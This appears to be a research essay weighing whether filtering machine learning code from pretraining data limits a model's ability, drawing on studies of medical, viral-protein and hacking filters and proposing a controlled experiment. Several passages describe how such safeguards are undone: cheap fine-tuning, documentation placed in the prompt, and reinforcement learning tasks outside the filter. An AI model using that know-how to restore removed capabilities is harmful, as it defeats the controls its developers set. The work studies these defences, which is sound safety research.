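Rathi and Radford measure a filter's effect as lost computation. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text. When they deleted whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they deleted individual tokens instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

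One likely reason for the difference is that a document filter leaves short medical passages in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that deletes whole code files would similarly leave the few lines of PyTorch in the plant app's web server and the training loops quoted on ordinary web pages.

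Another experiment tested the effect of labelling mistakes by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels and training new models on the result. A few more mistakes made the filter much less effective when mistakes were rare, but adding more made little difference when they were already common. So a gain of a few percentage points in accuracy may help more when the classifier is already accurate.

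A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this removed nearly all the medical text and a lot of other text, but larger models could still learn other subjects from what was left. However, the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

Random mistakes are an easier test than realistic ones, because a real filter tends to miss whole categories, such as programs in Julia. Some evidence about this comes from protein models, which learn to predict hidden parts of a protein much as a language model predicts words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models on data filtered to remove viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of all entries, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses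 that infect humans, 0.11% of entries. When they left some virus families in the data, a model with 650 million parameters performed about as well on those families as an unfiltered one.

By analogy, a filter that missed Julia would leave the model able to write machine learning code in Julia. The consequences would probably be worse than with proteins, because a training loop has the same four steps in every language. A model that learned those steps in Julia could apply them in Python with a little help from PyTorch's documentation.

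Roland and colleagues developed a method that is less affected by missed items than filtering is. It gives each restricted subject its own small module inside the model. Labelled text on the subject always updates that module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, and the developer can later switch the module off. When only part of the text was labelled, switching the module off removed far more of the model's ability in the subject than filtering did. Labels for machine learning code will always be incomplete, so the method is worth testing on code.

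So far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, even though they might be expected to learn more from the few files that slip through. Rathi and Radford found this with medicine, Roland and colleagues with models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues with proteins. In the protein study, this was mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster as they grew. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

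The trend may not continue in leading models, which are hundreds of times larger than any in these studies. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous ability from a handful of missed examples.

### Ordinary code that the filter removes

Wrong removals do most of their damage in the subjects closest to the target. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text and trained a model of about a billion parameters on the rest. They then measured the model's loss on test questions, here meaning how improbable it found the correct answers:

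| Subject | Increase in loss after filtering |
|---|---|
| Medicine, the target | 1.27 |
| Biology, the closest subject they hoped to keep | 0.44 |
| Other school and university subjects | 0.03 |

The damage in biology was about a third of the damage in medicine. Chen and colleagues similarly found that an aggressive weapons filter mainly harmed the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. The subjects closest to machine learning code are probably statistics, numerical optimisation and scientific simulation, so a developer should test those first.

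A filter for machine learning code would normally remove much less than a fifth of the corpus, but it could easily remove a fifth or more of the numerical Python code.

The filter might also make the model worse at reasoning in general, an objection Millidge considered. Some evidence supports this. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies, including one by Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), that found models reason better when their training data includes code. The suggested explanation is that code breaks problems into explicit steps.

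Newer results are more mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that billion-parameter models trained on a higher proportion of code tended to score better on a test of social reasoning (correlation 0.51) but worse on two tests of everyday physical situations (−0.94 and −0.77). These correlations measure how consistently scores changed with the proportion of code, not how much they changed, and according to the paper, the patterns may be different in larger models.

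Filtering out machine learning code would barely change the proportion of code in the corpus. Suppose code makes up 30% of a corpus, and 1% of the code is machine learning code. A filter with 95% recall and a 3% false alarm rate removes about 4% of the code, so code still makes up 29% of what is left. If the developer replaces the removed code with other code, the proportion doesn't change. General reasoning should therefore suffer only if machine learning code is unusually good training for it. That is possible, since this code combines mathematics with programming, but none of these studies tested it.

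If the filter's errors did cause a loss, artificial exercises might make up for some of it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract data generated by simple procedures, and suggests that this could teach reasoning separately from knowledge of particular subjects. Such exercises could give a model practice at following steps without showing it a training loop, but they wouldn't replace lost knowledge about physics simulations.

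### Learning the missing material later

The cost of restoring what a filter kept out, by training the model further, has varied enormously between experiments:

| Study | Extra training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million tokens of biology papers | Still behind the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Under $80 of GPU time for the largest model | Caught up |
| Glarou and Jaggi | About 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a novel | Caught up |

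Much of the difference probably comes from how each study measured catching up. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and a model can improve at that quickly by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts, which take longer to learn. Writing routine PyTorch code seems closer to the first task, because the same few patterns appear in almost every project.

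Fine-tuning was cheap even in the slow case. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* runs would cost about $50. *Deep Ignorance* argues that good data is harder to get, and notes that its biology documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle hardly exists for machine learning code, because anyone can download thousands of PyTorch projects for free, including the ones the filter removed.

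Later training may unintentionally restore some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This also improved its predictions for viral proteins, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also gained from the same training and stayed ahead. Training a language model on ordinary programming after pretraining might likewise restore some of its ability to write machine learning code. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that training on general encyclopaedia text restored no biothreat knowledge, so the extra training probably has to be on something related.

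Glarou and Jaggi found a way to make relearning harder. After filtering, they set aside the most strongly medical documents, which made up 5% of the original corpus. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they reversed the training update on those documents to make the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of its pretraining data.

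Suppression would make the filter's false alarms more harmful if it were applied to code. Deleting a wrongly flagged physics simulation only prevents the model from learning from it, while suppression also trains the model against it. Even a correctly flagged training script consists largely of ordinary Python, such as loops and function definitions. A developer who tried suppression should therefore use a much stricter cut-off than for deletion, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and check ordinary programming ability throughout.

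A developer sometimes wants relearning to be easy, so that its own engineers can use a copy of the released model without a second full training run. Rathi and Radford think that teaching the copy the material the filter removed would be reasonably efficient, because most of a filter's benefit comes early in training.

### Is machine learning a skill or a set of facts?

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. It contrasts these with general tendencies, such as writing offensive text, which other researchers have had trouble removing with filters. Machine learning engineering doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it involves both facts, such as the names of PyTorch's functions and the usual learning rate for a language model, and skills, such as working out why a training run has stopped improving. That skill depends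 on mathematics, debugging and careful comparison, all of which a model can learn from other material.

Even a perfect detector of machine learning code could be an imperfect filter. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't always the text that makes a model good at medicine. Similarly, a linear algebra textbook may help a model design neural networks more than a hundred copied tutorials do, but a code filter wouldn't remove it.

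Hacking is a closer comparison than biology because, like machine learning, it builds on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, versus 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The model kept its general coding skills, according to Moonshot, and still beat its predecessor at hacking.

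So filtering set Moonshot back by less than one generation of models. Perhaps the filter missed a lot of material, or perhaps a model that programs well enough can work out most hacking for itself. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If it's the second one, a machine learning filter would have a similarly modest effect on a leading model.

Moonshot also had to look beyond the usual training text, because its reinforcement learning environments included tasks involving vulnerability research, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Coding environments may well include machine learning tasks too, so a developer who filtered only the pretraining corpus could still train the model on those tasks during reinforcement learning.

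Users can also supply missing facts in the prompt, as *Deep Ignorance* confirmed with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject, made it harder for the filtered models to use the summaries. No defence tested in the paper withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

In biology, a developer could keep the missing information in a restricted database for trusted users, as the team suggests. That wouldn't work for PyTorch, whose manual is public. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for a long manual and several complete training programs. But finding an answer in a short summary is much easier than building a training system from a manual, so the biology test is only weak evidence about how much documentation would help.

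### The missing experiment

A direct test would train several models of the same size on different versions of one corpus:

| Model | Files removed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Baseline |
| B | Everything the filter flags | Overall effect, compared with A |
| C | Only the flagged files that reviewers confirm as machine learning code | Cost of wrong removals, compared with B |
| D | Everything the filter flags, plus the machine learning code it missed | Effect of missed files, compared with B |

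Each corpus would need the same number of tokens, so the researchers would replace what they removed with other text and code chosen the same way for every model. For C and D, a strong LLM could label a modest corpus and people could check samples of its decisions, since they couldn't check every file.

The experiment would cost roughly $300,000, or $75,000 for each of four models as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Each model would have 6.9 billion parameters and train on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² calculations by the standard estimate of six per parameter per token. The dollar figures use the GPU price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A set of smaller models would cost far less and could show whether the effect grows with model size.

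The simplest measurement is each model's loss on code it has never seen, measured separately for large-scale pretraining code, fine-tuning scripts, scientific simulations and ordinary software. Loss is useful because small models fail most complete engineering tasks, whether or not their training data was filtered. Short exercises, such as filling in a missing line of a training loop, would also work.

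For larger models, MLE-bench is a natural test of machine learning engineering, because it uses Kaggle competitions in which the model has to build and train a predictive system. KernelBench would cover fast GPU code. SWE-bench, in which models fix real problems in Python projects, is a reasonable test of ordinary programming, but its projects include scikit-learn, so the researchers should report those problems separately. ParEval would show whether the model had become worse at scientific and parallel computing. The difference between A's and B's scores on these tests matters more than the leading models' scores, because the leading models differ in much more than their training data.

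The researchers should then repeat the machine learning tests with PyTorch's manual in the prompt, and again after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, which is a sensible minimum, since a determined user could easily use more. A big difference between A and B that remained in both tests would be strong evidence that the filter works. If the difference disappeared when B could read the manual, the filter would mainly have removed B's knowledge of function names.
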